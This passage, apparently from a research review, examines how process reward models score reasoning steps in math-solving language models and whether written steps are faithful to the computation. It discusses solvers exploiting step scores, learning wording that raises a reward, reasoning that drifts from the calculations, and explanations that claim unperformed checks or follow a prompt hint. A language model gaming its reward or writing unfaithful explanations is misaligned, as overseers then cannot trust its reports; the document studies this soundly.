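Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid a fixed PRM altogether. They train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to predict from the solver's latest solutions whether the final answer is right. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

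where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. A token earns a positive reward if the training made it more likely. The solver also receives a reward for the final answer. Since the reward model keeps learning from new solutions, a trick that raises the reward without improving the answers should stop working after a while.

Their solver reached the same training reward as one trained on answers alone in 2.5 times fewer steps. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven tests of mathematics and programming, compared with 38.1%. (The paper prints 36.9 for the latter, which doesn't match the seven accuracies it lists.)

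This is good evidence that finer-grained rewards can speed up learning, but it doesn't support the argument about interpretability, because no person or model judged the individual steps. The rewards come entirely from final answers, and a token gets credit if it is typical of solutions that succeed.

The table collects the main comparisons. Each row uses its own solver and test sets, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

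| Study | Solver size | PRM only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 7B | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B | 10.0 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 7B | 40.9 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5B | – | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Cui and colleagues | 7B | – | 38.1 | 41.0 |

Step scores helped in every row where training also used final answers. Used alone, they at best matched final answers, and only until the solver learned to exploit them. The studies judge success mainly by final answers, which don't measure whether the solutions became easier for a person to follow.

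### Training on a score that ignores the words

If a PRM scores only the equations, "Add the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 18" earns the same reward as a step that correctly says to subtract them, so training neither checks nor improves the solver's explanations.

The wording wouldn't change at random, however, because each calculation depends on the words the solver has already written. If "add" makes the solver more likely to write 60 + 42 = 102, solutions with that word will receive lower scores on average, and training will discourage it. This indirect pressure favours words that help the solver calculate, whether or not they help a human reader. A solver could learn private abbreviations, or use a sentence as a cue for the right operation even though the sentence describes a different one. The explanations could then match the calculations less and less while the step scores kept rising.

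Whether this happens in practice is an open question. One could sample a few hundred of a solver's steps before and after training and have people mark the steps where the words don't match the equations. A fair comparison would involve training one solver with a PRM that receives the words and another with a PRM that doesn't.

The Skywork run shows a different danger, because the score did respond to words and the solver learned to use words that raised it. The argument about interpretability requires a PRM to respond to whatever makes a person endorse the explanation, not just to the explanation itself, and to keep doing so while the solver searches for alternatives.

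### Valid, readable and relied-on steps

Even a PRM that scored explanations accurately would not show whether the solver uses the steps it writes. A step is valid if it follows from what came before, readable if a person can follow what it does and why, and relied on if the solver used it to reach the answer. Four versions of the baker's second step show that a step can have some of these properties without the others.

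| Step | Valid | Readable | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take away the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 18," from a solver that goes on to divide the 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, from a solver that remembered the answer 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Take away the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 24," followed by 24 ÷ 6 = 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "q → 18," where only the solver's later steps reveal what q means | Yes | No | Yes |

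A PRM could in principle learn to judge whether a step is valid or readable, since both depend on the text. Whether the solver relies on the step depends on the solver. The first two rows contain the same sentence, so a PRM that receives only the text must give them the same score.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how much the text reveals about a related property, a step's importance. Let $V_t$ be the chance that the solver ends with the answer it originally gave if it starts again after step $t$. The importance of the step is

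$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}.$$

A rollout label estimates a similar chance for the correct answer, so a step's importance resembles the change from one rollout label to the next. Du and colleagues studied solutions by small Qwen3 models to 180 problems. They had the original solver write 50 continuations per step, compared with eight in Math-Shepherd, and called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 0.1.

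Fewer than one step in fifty was consequential, and these steps can look like any others. In one solution, the solver wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this sentence changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That sentence led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance of its final answer from 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues found that language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying the consequential steps. On their scale, guessing scores about 0.02, and noise in the labels limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.6. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. They may have done better on wrong answers partly by picking the step that states the answer, which is often the consequential step in those solutions.

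An answer can rely on a step that has no importance in this sense, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If a strong solver always gets the baker's problem right, $V_t$ is 1 after every step and no step has any importance. The answer may still depend on 60 − 42 = 18, since the solver would write that subtraction again in each continuation. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reason at length, more often have a high chance of success from the first step. They infer that these models have effectively solved such problems before they begin to write. That inference goes too far, because here too each continuation includes all the remaining reasoning. A high initial chance shows only that the model reliably solves the problem once it has written everything out.

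*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that probes on a model's activations can predict which steps are important, even when the labels are derived from another model. If the probed model only reads the other model's text, the text must contain some of this information in a form that judges fail to use. A scorer with access to the solver's activations might still do better than one that only reads the text.

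### When the answer line outweighs the working

A common way to test whether a model relies on part of a written solution is to corrupt that part and see whether the model's answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on where the solution states its answer. Corrupting the last third of GSM8K solutions lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points. When the line stating the answer was removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the final steps came from that line.

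A more direct test used correct working followed by a wrong answer in the last line. In the baker example, this would be three correct steps followed by "The answer is 4." Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 1% for one with 32 billion.

These models were reading finished solutions. When Garcia checked models while they were writing solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers were settled early. A model's answer can therefore depend on the steps as it writes them, even if those steps don't affect its output when it reads them back.

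A PRM also reads steps that are already written, and most of the PRMs in these experiments have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Garcia suggests that PRMs may reward stating an answer more than the reasoning, but did not test any PRMs. This is plausible for PRMs trained on rollout labels, which already tend to depend on the final step. Researchers could test it with little effort by scoring the same working with a correct and an incorrect last line, and then scoring flawed working with a correct last line.

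### Could unsupervised explanations be more candid?

A score that ignores the explanation may have an advantage, because it doesn't train the solver to write explanations that please a judge. A solver that gets no reward for sounding careful has less incentive to report a check it didn't perform or to hide that it guessed. Someone who later reads the explanation to find out how the solver works might therefore learn more from it than from one that had been trained to score well. On this view, the finding that equations suffice is good news, since developers could supervise the calculations without supervising the words.

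The Skywork run gives this reply some support, because it shows how quickly a solver can learn wording that raises its score. The proposal can also be put into practice by withholding the thoughts from the PRM, so that it can't reward their style.

But an explanation can be inaccurate even when the solver isn't rewarded for making it pleasing. The solver that remembers the answer 3 can still write a tidy derivation because its training data contains many of them. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This suggests that unsupervised explanations deserve more trust on problems the solver can't answer without writing out its reasoning, and less on easy or familiar ones.

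Their own experiment with hints fits this. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a remark in the prompt that suggested an answer. Without the remark, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but the steps rarely changed the answer it was heading toward. Only 15% of those responses contained a consequential step, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time.
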